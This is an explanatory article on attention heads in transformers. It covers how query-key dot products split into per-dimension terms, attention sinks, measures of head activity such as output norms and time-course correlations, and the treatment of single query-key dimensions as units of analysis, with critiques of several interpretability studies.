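# Attention heads and query-key dimensions as units of analysis in transformers, and how their activity over a text is measured

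## How an attention head turns queries and keys into attention

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each small piece of the text, and revises those vectors layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models descend from it. Its characteristic operation, attention, updates the vector at one place in the text with a weighted mixture of information from the vectors at other places. Every attention layer has several attention heads, which perform this operation in parallel, each with its own weights.

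Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often describe a transformer by what each attention head does. For example, one head copies names, and another links each word to the word before it. A head works by comparing two short lists of numbers, a query and a key, so a finer description can follow a single entry of those lists through a text. Whether it is sensible to measure a head or a single entry depends on what each contributes to the computation.

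### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly shorter than words and longer than letters. In *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, Krishnamurthy (2026) gives the prefix "re", the root "talk" and the word "of" as examples, and puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. The model has a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it looks up the vector of every token in the text. In the original transformer, each vector had 512 entries.

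From then on each token has a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Layers never replace it. They compute something from it and add the result back. For a single token, *From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes the update at layer l as

r_l = r_(l−1) + Σ_h a_(l,h) + m_l

Here a_(l,h) is the vector that head h adds, and m_l is the vector that the layer's feed-forward network adds. The feed-forward network works on each token separately, so only the heads move information between tokens.

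A layer's attention output is exactly the sum of one vector per head, though the usual code doesn't compute it that way. Vaswani and colleagues concatenate the heads' results and multiply the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, and multiply each head's result by its own block. These products add up to the same output, so "the output of head 7" refers to a definite vector.

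### Scores, weights and the head output

Training settles four matrices for each head: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Write x_a for the residual stream at token a. The first three matrices project it down to a query, a key and a value:

q_a = W_Q x_a,  k_a = W_K x_a,  v_a = W_V x_a

The query and the key have the same number of entries, d, often 64 or 128. The head compares the query of token a with the key of every token b, converts the results into weights, and mixes the values in those proportions:

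- attention score: s_ab = (q_a · k_b) / √d
- attention weight: w_ab = exp(s_ab) / Σ_c exp(s_ac)
- head output: o_a = W_O Σ_b w_ab v_b

The softmax makes every weight positive and makes the weights for each query add up to 1. Saying that token a "attends to" token b means only that w_ab is large. W_O then maps the weighted mixture of values back to the full width of the residual stream.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large when d is large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so its typical size grows with √d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into regions where its gradients are tiny, which would slow learning. Their heads had 64 dimensions, so they divided the scores by 8.

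Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity. This makes those tokens' weights zero, so a prediction cannot draw on them. BERT, a model Google released in 2018 for analysing text, has no causal mask, so each token can attend to tokens on both sides.

W_Q and W_K determine where a head takes information from, while W_V and W_O determine what it takes and what it adds at the destination. The entries of queries and keys are therefore never added to the residual stream, and they affect the rest of the model only through the attention weights. Apart from the normalisation, each weight depends on one query vector and one key vector. *Multi-Token Attention* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a bottleneck. To find a sentence that mentions both "Alice" and "rabbit", a standard head needs a single query that already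 encodes both words. Using one head for each word does not help, because standard attention has no step that combines the two heads' weights.

Most current models rescale x_a to a standard length before a head reads it, a step the formulas leave out. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, point out that the rescaling divides the whole vector by one common factor, so information unrelated to a head can still lengthen or shorten its queries and keys. They simulated this interference in a transformer trained on addition by adding noise to the lengths of its query, key and value vectors. Where a head had put at least 95% of its weight on one token, noise of about 11% made it switch to a different token in roughly 1% of cases. Heads therefore tolerate moderate interference, but the size of a query entry partly reflects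 whatever else the residual stream holds at that token.

### The score is a sum over dimensions

A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. With q[i] for the i-th entry of a query,

q_a · k_b = Σ_i q_a[i] k_b[i]

Each index i is a query-key dimension, one coordinate that the head's queries and keys share. For a text of n tokens, the products q_a[i] k_b[i] for all pairs of tokens fill an n-by-n table, the product matrix of dimension i. A head with 64 dimensions has 64 such tables, and adding them cell by cell gives exactly the table of unscaled scores.

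Take the smallest head in which this can be seen, with two dimensions, reading a text of two tokens, A and B, without a causal mask. Let each token's query equal its key:

q_A = k_A = (2, 1)  and  q_B = k_B = (−2, 1)

A's query has a score of 2·2 + 1·1 = 5 with A's own key and 2·(−2) + 1·1 = −3 with B's key. Dividing by √2 gives about 3.54 and −2.12, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.997 on A and 0.003 on B. For B's query, the weights are reversed, with about 0.003 on A and 0.997 on B.

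| Query | Key | Product in dimension 1 | Product in dimension 2 | Unscaled score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.997 |
| A | B | −4 | 1 | −3 | 0.003 |
| B | A | −4 | 1 | −3 | 0.003 |
| B | B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.997 |

Each token attends almost entirely to itself. Before multiplication by W_O, the head's result at A is 0.997 v_A + 0.003 v_B for any value vectors v_A and v_B.

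### Constants that the softmax removes

Dimension 2 contributes 1 to every score in the table, and deleting it would change no attention weight at all. A's unscaled scores would be 4 and −4 in place of 5 and −3, with the same gap of 8. The gap is all that counts, because the ratio of two weights for the same query is

w_ab / w_ac = exp(s_ab − s_ac)

In the example, the scaled gap is 8/√2, or about 5.66, so the first weight is about 286 times the second for either pair of scores. Deleting dimension 1 instead makes both of A's scores 1, so A's attention splits evenly.

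Adding any constant c to all of one query's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) gives a one-line proof: the addition multiplies every exponential in the softmax's numerator and denominator by e^c, and the factor cancels. Software relies on this whenever it computes a softmax, first subtracting the largest score from every score to keep the exponentials from overflowing.

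Some models add a fixed vector, called a bias, to every key. This adds the dot product of q_a and the bias to each of a's scores. That number is the same for every key, so it cancels in the same way, and *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) classes the key bias as redundant. A bias on the queries does not cancel, because its dot product with k_b differs from key to key.

So in a table of scores with queries as rows and keys as columns, adding a constant to a whole row does not affect attention, but adding one to a whole column does. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) deliberately uses the column case. Its modified heads compute one extra number per key token, the same for all queries, and add it to the scores, which multiplies that token's attention weight before normalisation. In the two-token example, adding 8 to both unscaled scores in B's column would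 raise A's score for B from −3 to 5, and A would then attend equally to both tokens.

Dimension 2 has no effect on attention here only because A and B have the same second key entry. A third token with the key (2, −1) would get a score of 3 from A's query, against 5 for A's own key, and the difference would come entirely from dimension 2. A dimension's effect on attention therefore depends on how its key entries vary across the text, so an activity formula built on raw products can give a high value to a dimension that has no effect.

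### Rotary positions and shared keys

Apart from the mask, nothing in the formulas so far depends on word order. The original transformer added position signals to the token vectors at the start. The common method now is rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data. RoPE groups a head's dimensions into pairs and rotates queries and keys in the plane of each pair, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair j turns by θ_j = 10000^(−2(j−1)/d) radians per token. In a 64-dimensional head, the fastest pair completes a rotation about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 47,000. When the score is computed for a query at position t and a key at position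 s, the two rotations combine into a single rotation by the offset s − t, so their positions affect the score only through that offset. Rotation leaves the length of a vector unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, and RoPE does not rotate the values.

The pairing varies between models. Krishnamurthy pairs neighbouring dimensions, such as 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a layout that pairs each entry in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half, so in a 64-dimensional head, dimension 1 is paired with dimension 33. Anyone who looks up a dimension by its number has to know which layout the model uses.

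With RoPE, the score still splits into one product per dimension, as long as the products use the rotated entries. Suppose A is at position 0, B is at position 1, and RoPE rotates the two-dimensional head's queries and keys by one radian per position. Each token's score with itself stays at 5, but the score between A and B falls from −3 to about −4.99. For A's query, the product in dimension 2 is still 1 with A's own key but is now about −1.14 with B's, so dimension 2, which had cancelled out before, now helps to separate the keys.

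Grouped-query attention divides a layer's query heads into groups that each share a single set of keys and values. This speeds up text generation, because a model that generates one token at a time has to reload the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, and moving that data through memory takes much of the time. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) converted T5 XXL, a Google text model, by averaging the key and value matrices within each group and then training the model for another 5% of its original schedule. With separate keys and values for every head, the model scored an average of 47.2 on summarisation, translation and question answering and took 1.51 seconds per sample. With eight groups it scored 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds, and with one set for all heads it scored 46.6 and took 0.24 seconds. Heads in the same group still have their own W_Q, and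 so their own scores and weights. But their product matrices are computed from the same keys, so dimension 5 of one head uses the same key values as dimension 5 of every other head in the group, which is not the case in an ordinary layer.

### Units of analysis: layer, head, dimension

A unit of analysis is the part of a model that a researcher measures and then makes a claim about. In the claim "This head was active during the dialogue", the unit is the head. There are three obvious candidates in attention, from coarsest to finest: the whole attention layer, the head, and the query-key dimension. BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two original versions, has 12 attention layers, with 12 heads per layer (144 in total) and 64 query-key dimensions per head (9,216 in total).

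The word "neuron" is best left out of this list. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) reserve it for values in the feed-forward network immediately after an elementwise nonlinear function, and use "unit" or "dimension" for single entries of other vectors. The distinction matters because a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately encourages the network to align meaningful features with single entries. A plain head applies no such function between the projections and the dot product, and Morrow proves that one can remix the rows of W_Q and W_K in matching ways without changing any score.

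A layer adds a vector to the residual stream, and that vector is exactly the sum of its heads' outputs, so one can subtract a head's output and examine what remains. A dimension's contribution can be separated exactly only in the score, which is a sum over dimensions. The exponential turns that sum into a product, in which each dimension multiplies a token's unnormalised weight by exp(q_a[i] k_b[i] / √d). The softmax then divides by a total that depends on every dimension and every visible token. For A's query in the example, dimension 1 multiplies A's weight by about 16.9 and B's by about 0.06, while dimension 2 multiplies both by about 2.03. The resulting weight of 0.997 on A cannot be divided into separate parts for dimensions 1 and 2.

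## Measuring the activity of a whole head over a text

To check a claim such as "this head was active during the dialogue", a researcher has to turn the head's behaviour at every token into a number. The researcher can measure the attention weights or the head output. Many measures use only the weights, which are easy to plot and always lie between 0 and 1. But a head can put nearly all its weight on one token and still add almost nothing to the residual stream, so the same head can count as active by its weights and inactive by its output.

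### Statistics of the attention pattern

For the query of token a, three simple statistics are:

- entropy: −Σ_b w_ab ln w_ab
- mean distance: Σ_b w_ab |a − b|
- share of attention on a token type: the sum of w_ab over all tokens b of that type

Entropy is low when the weight sits on a few tokens and highest when it is spread evenly. In the two-token example, each query had weights of 0.997 and 0.003, which gives an entropy of about 0.02, compared with a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. Mean distance separates heads that attend to nearby tokens from those that attend to much earlier ones. The third statistic can measure, for example, how much attention goes to punctuation. The values of any of these statistics at each token form a time course for the head, and averaging them over the text gives a single score.

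The length of the text affects all three. Under a causal mask, the a-th token can attend to a tokens, so its maximum entropy is ln a, which rises from 0 at the first token to 6.9 at the thousandth. The entropy of a head that always spreads its weight evenly would therefore rise even though its behavior stayed the same. Dividing by ln a removes this drift, but shares of attention have no equally simple correction. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, flagged heads whose average weight on the first token exceeded a threshold. To flag 15% of the heads in one 7-billion-parameter model, they needed a threshold of 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but only 0.077 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose prompts ran to about 3,000 tokens.

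More elaborate statistics can also mislead. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, score how a head's attention pattern responds when the input tokens swap positions. A head is positional if its weights stay at the same positions, and symbolic if they move with the tokens. In a small model that they trained from scratch, both scores started high because an untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, and an even pattern meets both criteria. They also plotted the entropy, which was high at that stage and so shows that the attention was nearly even.

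### Attention sinks

Because the softmax makes each query's weights add up to 1, a head must assign all of that weight even when no token matches the query well. In trained language models, most of it then usually goes to the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information.

Sinks take up a large share of all attention. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, report that the largest weight frequently falls on the first token in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and similar models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of Llama 405B's attention in a typical prompt falls on the start marker. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token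 Context?* (2026) cites an average of 46.7% for a 15-billion-parameter model, with 83% in one layer. The sink is not always the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token and that Llama-2-7B divides the weight between two sinks.

Attention to the start marker usually moves very little information. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SinkRouter*, measured value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the start marker's value vector has a length close to zero across the layers, while those of other tokens are much longer. Suppose a head puts at least 1 − δ of its weight on the start marker, whose value vector has length at most ε, and no other value vector is longer than V. By the triangle inequality, the weighted sum of the value vectors has length at most ε + δV. With 90% of the weight on the marker, ε = 0.1 and V = 5, this limit is 0.6,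 whereas a head that put all its weight on one ordinary token could reach 5.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, that works this way. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. Among the tokens they plotted, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. A time course of this head's first-token share would be high almost everywhere and would drop only after an apostrophe, where the head is active.

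Barbero and colleagues argue that models benefit from having heads idle much of the time, since this slows the mixing of information between tokens. When they changed one word of a prompt from "greatest" to "best", Gemma's representations of the other tokens changed much more if the prompt had no start marker.

### Attention weighted by the value vectors

An obvious repair is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it brings in. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed this measure before the term "attention sink" existed. For a query at a and a key at b, it is

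w_ab ‖W_O v_b‖

They applied the new formula to BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that many heads attend heavily to the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places between and after passages. By this measure, the separator contributed little. Its attention weight and the length of its transformed value had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two factors tended to cancel. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

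Rarer words also had longer transformed values. Frequency rank had a rank correlation of 0.75 with length but almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). Some of the selection that people had looked for in BERT's attention weights therefore happened in its value vectors.

This measure works well for finding how much token b contributed to token a. Summing it over b works less well for scoring a whole head, because long contribution vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel out.

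### The length of the head output

The length of the head output avoids this problem, since it is computed after the addition. Write z(t) for the head's weighted mixture of values at token t. The measure is

x(t) = ‖W_O z(t)‖

Papers that use row vectors write this norm as ‖z(t)W_O‖. To see how the measures disagree, suppose a query has three visible tokens, a start marker and two words, whose values after multiplication by W_O are (0.1, 0), (3, 4) and (−3, −4).

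| Weights on marker, word 1, word 2 | Entropy | Sum of weighted lengths | Length of head output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.39 | 4.76 | 4.25 |
| 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.95 | 4.51 | 0.01 |

Entropy cannot distinguish the first case, where the head is nearly idle, from the second, where it copies a word. The sum of weighted lengths distinguishes those two but fails in the third case, where the contributions of the two words cancel.

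Some researchers instead use ‖z(t)‖, the length before multiplying by W_O. This is convenient but less well defined, because doubling every entry of W_V and halving every entry of W_O would double ‖z(t)‖ without changing the function the model computes. In practice the difference may be modest. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used both versions to find removable heads in three models. They could remove an average of 8.60% of heads using the length before W_O and 8.29% using the length after it, though neither version was better in every model.

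Scale also differs between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1.0 can be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore divide a head's average output length by the average over all heads in its layer. Liu and colleagues instead divide the output length by the length of the residual stream entering the attention block, to measure the relative size of what the head adds. On that measure, in most layers, heads with more than 70% of their attention weight on the start marker added much less than heads with under 30%.

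Removing heads is a more direct check on these scores. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took 14 models and 12 measures, set to zero the heads that each measure marked as inactive on a given input, and recorded what share they could remove before accuracy on MMLU fell by more than 1%. On average, they could remove 4.61% of heads when choosing by first-token weight and 12.18% when choosing by the best of the other measures. The second figure is biased upward because the best of the eleven was picked for each model after the fact. But in the three models just mentioned, a single fixed measure, output length relative to the layer, reached 8.60% against 2.64% for first-token weight, so the advantage doesn't depend on picking a measure for each model.

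Liu and colleagues could skip far more heads. While a model generated text, they zeroed the outputs of heads that seemed about to attend to the start marker, targeting about 60% of heads, and accuracy stayed competitive on long-context tests. One likely reason for the gap is that they chose which heads to skip at every generated token, whereas Sandoval-Segura and colleagues silenced a head for an entire input. A head that is idle at most tokens may still be needed at a few, which an average over the text does not show.

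### Sinks that carry information, and models without sinks

Output length also has a weakness, which appears with a second kind of sink. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, trained small models on two tasks. One task required a head to output nothing for certain tokens, and the head learned a sink with a value near zero. The other required the model to add information from one token to all the others. In that task, the sink had a value of ordinary length, and the outputs at different tokens were nearly multiples of a single vector.

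They then found both kinds of sink in DINOv2-Giant, an image model. Some sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, had values less than a fifth of the usual length. Others, in deeper layers, had values of normal length and sent out one shared vector. In further tests on pretrained image models, setting the sink's value to zero made little difference for the first kind and a clear difference for the second. The attention maps look the same for both kinds, but x(t) differs. However, a head that broadcasts one vector to the whole input has a high, flat time course, and x(t) alone cannot distinguish it from a head that writes something different at every token. Distinguishing these also requires looking at the directions of the outputs.

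Newer designs also change what the attention weights mean. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies each head's output by a learned gate that depends on the query, and models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens have no attention sink. A gate close to zero can silence a head whatever its attention pattern, so a head's activity in these models has to be measured from its output after the gate. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a less effective approach, a learnable sink outside the text for unwanted attention. This sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the final model has no learnable sink.

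### From time courses to correlations

Comparing the heads' time courses shows which heads are active at the same moments. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow their method from brain imaging, where researchers correlate the activity of brain regions over time. They run a model on a large, varied sample of text, record x(t) = ‖z(t)W_O‖ for every head, and compute the Pearson correlation between each pair of time courses. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 523,776 correlations.

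Many of these correlations could arise without any special relation between the two heads. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so anything that makes the stream unusual at one token can affect many of them at once. To reduce this confound, Li and colleagues compute the length r(t) of the residual stream at each token and fit each head's time course as

x_i(t) = α_i + β_i r(t) + e_i(t)

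They then correlate the remainders e_i(t) instead of the original values. If two heads each have a correlation of 0.8 with r(t) and 0.64 with each other, their remainders have zero correlation, because the shared dependence on r(t) accounts for all of the 0.64.

This correction removes only a small part of what heads share, because the residual stream is a vector with thousands of entries and r(t) is one number. In their formula, r(t) also has the layer index 0, which suggests that it measures the stream as it enters the first layer. In Llama, the stream at that point is the vector of the current token, so r(t) would depend only on which token it is. These models also rescale the stream before the heads read it, so its raw length doesn't reach them directly. Two heads that both respond to the end of a quotation, for example, would stay correlated after the correction. Li and colleagues still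 find strong correlations within layers in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, and attribute them to the shared stream.

### A null model that keeps the rhythm

Neighbouring tokens are also not independent observations. If a head is active throughout a passage of dialogue, hundreds of consecutive values are high together. Two series that change this slowly can easily correlate by chance. Suppose two unrelated series each have a correlation of 0.9 between one token and the next, fading geometrically with distance. A thousand tokens then provide only about as much evidence about the correlation between them as 105 independent pairs would, and chance correlations are about three times as large as the usual formula predicts.

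A phase-randomised null deals with this. A Fourier transform rewrites a time course as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. The phase determines where the wave's peaks fall. One keeps the amplitudes, replaces the phases with random ones and transforms back. The new series has the same power spectrum, so it fluctuates as slowly or quickly as the original, but its peaks fall in different places. Repeating this thousands of times, separately for each head, shows how large correlations get from the heads' individual rhythms alone.

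Li and colleagues include this null among their four, and describe it as also preserving the distribution of each head's values. But plain phase randomisation keeps the mean and variance while pushing the values towards a bell curve, which is a poor match for a head with rare, sharp spikes, such as Gemma's apostrophe head.

More importantly, the null destroys all coordination between heads, including any that comes from processing the same text. A correlation that exceeds the null shows that two heads vary together, but not whether one influences the other. The paper's main results rely on different nulls, which shuffle the head labels and leave the time courses unchanged.

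### Results in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 Small

The first test uses a known structure, the grouping of query heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The model uses grouped-query attention, which divides the 32 query heads in each layer into eight groups of four. Before collecting data, Li and colleagues predicted that heads in the same group would have more similar time courses than heads in different groups of the same layer. On about 50,000 tokens of text, the average magnitude of the correlation was 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between groups. None of 10,000 random regroupings gave as large a gap.

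This is a good check that the method can detect real structure, but it is weak evidence that grouped heads do the same job. Part of the result follows from the formula for x(t). Grouped heads share their values, so a token with a long value vector has the same long vector for all four heads, and their outputs tend to grow together wherever they attend to it. Li and colleagues reply that the heads could still have diverged, since each has its own W_Q and W_O.

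They also used an algorithm to sort the heads into communities, which are sets of heads that have strong positive correlations with one another. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads fell into the same community, compared with 68.5% after shuffling heads within layers. The shuffled baseline is high because the groups are small. If four heads were each assigned to one of two communities by a coin toss, about 69% would land in the same community on average.

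The procedure also seems to favour a few large communities. Li and colleagues try 16 values of a parameter γ, where higher values produce more and smaller communities, and keep the result with the highest modularity, a score for how well the heads separate. But their formula subtracts a penalty proportional to γ, so the best possible score can only fall as γ rises. This biases the choice towards the lowest value.

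In the second test, Li and colleagues checked whether the correlations can recover a known mechanism. In 2023 Wang and colleagues had identified 26 heads in GPT-2 Small that work together on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". They sorted these heads into seven roles by intervening on the model. Li and colleagues sorted all 144 heads into communities using 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, without reference to this task, and compared the communities with the seven roles. They measured agreement by normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 if communities and roles are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

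| Condition | NMI with the seven roles |
|---|---|
| Trained model, plain correlation | 0.41 |
| Trained model, residual-stream length regressed out | 0.37 |
| Model with random weights | 0.05 |
| Trained model, role labels shuffled (average) | about 0.17 |

The recovery is partial. The shuffled labels are a fairer baseline than the random weights because, with only 26 heads and seven roles, some agreement arises by chance. The advantage over shuffling is still statistically clear, with p-values of 0.0003 and 0.002.

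Depth could explain some of this agreement, however. In this circuit, the heads that detect a repeated name are in the first few layers, and those that copy the answer are in the last three. Since correlations are strong within layers, communities that only followed depth would already agree somewhat with the roles. Shuffling the labels across all 26 heads doesn't control for this. Shuffling within layers, as in the Llama test, would at least show how much agreement remains when depth is held fixed.

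### What correlation between heads leaves out

Across a whole model, correlated activity between two heads is very weak evidence that the weights connect them strongly. Li and colleagues tested this by calculating, for each pair of heads in different layers, how strongly the earlier head's output directions feed into the later head's queries, keys and values. If correlated heads were mostly heads that pass information to each other, pairs with stronger paths should have higher activity correlations. The correlation between path strength and activity correlation was only 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B, −0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M. It was higher in some parts of the models, reaching 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia.

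Two heads whose output lengths correlate may still write different things. The circuit in GPT-2 Small contains heads that raise the probability of the correct name and others that lower it. Both kinds attend to that name, so their outputs can be long at the same token while pushing the prediction in opposite directions.

The same limitation applies to other work that reduces each head's output to its length. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded ‖z(t)‖ for each head while models generated 100-token answers. They then estimated how much of the information about a pair of heads' next values is redundant (available from either head alone) and how much is synergistic (available only from both together). Synergy was highest in the middle layers, and removing the most synergistic heads changed the models'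 predictions more than removing heads in random order. This intervention provides better evidence than correlation alone. But the random heads came from all depths, so the larger effect could be due to the synergistic heads' position in the middle layers rather than their synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also acknowledge that a single length cannot capture the content of a head's output.

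Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, average each head's query vector over the answer to each of 400 questions. They then compare heads by canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of one head's dimensions and another's that correlate most strongly. The result does not depend on how each head's coordinates are arranged, so two heads can be compared even if dimension 5 of one does not correspond to dimension 5 of the other.

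That flexibility makes chance agreement a serious problem. With 400 questions, two unrelated heads with 128 dimensions of random noise each would have a largest canonical correlation of about 0.93. Huang and colleagues reduce the risk by first dropping directions with little variance, but their similarity score still grows with the number of directions they keep. Because the score compares queries, it reflects what heads look for but not what they write. A head that attends to the start marker throughout the answer still has query vectors like any other head. Averaging over the answer also removes the time course.

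## Treating one query-key dimension as a unit

Canonical correlation compares heads without regard to how each arranges its coordinates. Other researchers treat single coordinates as the units of analysis. The idea grew out of BertViz, a visualization tool for BERT and GPT-2 that Vig (2019) presented in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*.

One of the tool's three views, the neuron view, shows how a head computes its attention weights. The user picks a token, and the view draws its query as a strip of 64 coloured cells, one for each coordinate, next to a similar strip for each key. Vig called each coordinate a neuron. A third strip shows the query and key multiplied entry by entry, followed by their dot product and the attention weight. Blue cells are positive, orange cells are negative, and a stronger colour means a larger magnitude.

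The third strip, which shows the products, is the most informative. Reversing the sign of coordinate i in all of a head's queries and keys would swap blue and orange in the first two strips, but the products would keep their colours and the model would behave exactly as before. The colour of a query cell is therefore meaningful only together with the colour of the key cell it multiplies.

### A BERT head that attends to the separator

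In the blog post *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2*, Vig applied this view to a head in BERT-base (layer 7, head 3, counting from 0) that puts most of its attention on the separator. The separator's keys had large positive or negative values at a few coordinates and values near zero at most others. The queries of ordinary words tended to have the same signs as the separator's keys at those coordinates, so the products there were large and positive. Vig concluded that a small group of coordinates was dedicated to matching the separator.

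That explains where the head attends, but not what the attention does. Vig suggested that it might pass information about the sentence to the individual words. But Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator contributes little in BERT-base, so large products at these coordinates may mark the tokens where the head has little effect.

A few coordinates also control a head in BERT's first layer that spreads its attention evenly over the words of one sentence. BERT takes two sentences at a time and adds a vector to each token to mark which sentence it belongs to. At two to four coordinates, a query and a key had the same sign if they came from the same sentence and opposite signs otherwise. Dimension 1 in the two-token example worked the same way.

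By contrast, in Vig's third BERT head, which attends to the next word, most coordinates contributed to the score, and different ones had large products at positions 2, 8 and 14. Vig attributes this to each query having to single out one of 512 possible positions, which is hard to do with a few coordinates.

Two coordinates could in principle distinguish the 512 keys if the keys were spaced evenly around a circle and each query pointed at the key it needed. But neighbouring keys would be only 0.7 degrees apart. To give the right key about 150 times the weight of its neighbour, queries and keys would need a length of about 730, whereas a vector of 64 entries of size 1 has length 8. With 64 coordinates, vectors of ordinary length can point in 512 clearly different directions, and the individual coordinates of a head that uses them this way need not have separate functions.

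### A GPT-2 head whose attention fades with distance

The second well-known reading concerns a head in GPT-2 small (layer 1, head 10). Its attention weights decline smoothly with distance from the query, except for the weight on the first token, which serves as a sink. Vig noticed that the queries of all tokens except the first were nearly identical, and that at a few coordinates the product of query and key also fell steadily with distance.

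Together, these two observations suggest a simple mechanism. If every token has the same query, a key gets the same score whichever token is attending to it. Suppose this score rises by c with each step forward in the text. Each visible token then gets e^c times the weight of the one before it. Because the causal mask hides everything after the current token, the current token gets the largest weight, and the weights shrink exponentially going back from it. The head only needs keys that encode each token's absolute position, so it doesn't have to compute distances. GPT-2 provides this position information by adding position vectors to its tokens at the start.

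Vig inferred from the similar queries that the head's attention depends little on the content of the text, but similar queries are not enough to show this, because the keys could still depend on the words. A head with identical queries could, for example, always attend most to commas.

Vig also suggested adjusting these coordinates to make attention fade more slowly for scientific texts and faster for children's stories. In the simple mechanism above, halving the relevant query entries would halve c. If c were 0.1, the attention weight would halve about every 7 tokens before the change and every 14 after it. Vig's later version of the paper, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), also suggests editing the weights that produce these entries. Both ideas remained proposals. The strips show exactly how the coordinates add up to the scores in one text, but not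 whether GPT-2's predictions depend on the fading.

Some later visualization tools use larger units. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots whole queries and keys as points in a shared space. HeadVis (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) colours each token by the largest attention weight from its query to any key.

### The unit (layer, head, i)

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Coupling Artificial Neurons in BERT and Biological Neurons in the Human Brain*, turned the neuron view into a formal definition. They set aside the softmax, wrote the score as a sum over dimensions, and defined each dimension as one artificial neuron:

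unit (l, h, i) = dimension i of the queries and keys of head h in layer l

BERT-base has 9,216 of these units. Liu and colleagues write L8H2D51 for dimension 51 of head 2 in layer 8. They number the layers from 1 to 12, whereas Vig starts at 0, so their layer 8 is Vig's layer 7. To get a time course for each unit that they could compare with brain recordings, they averaged the unit's products over short stretches of text.

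It makes sense to count the query entry and the key entry as one unit, because a query entry affects the score only through the key entry it multiplies. The query entry's size is also arbitrary, since doubling coordinate i in all of a head's queries and halving it in all of the keys would leave every product the same.

Liu and colleagues also describe the attention matrix as splitting into d independent components. "Independent" is too strong, because the softmax makes each component's effect depend on all the others, and the components' entries can rise and fall together over a text.

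The units also overlap in models with grouped-query attention. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads with 128 dimensions each, which gives 131,072 units. But four heads share each set of keys, so there are only 32,768 separate key coordinates.

### Other things called attention neurons

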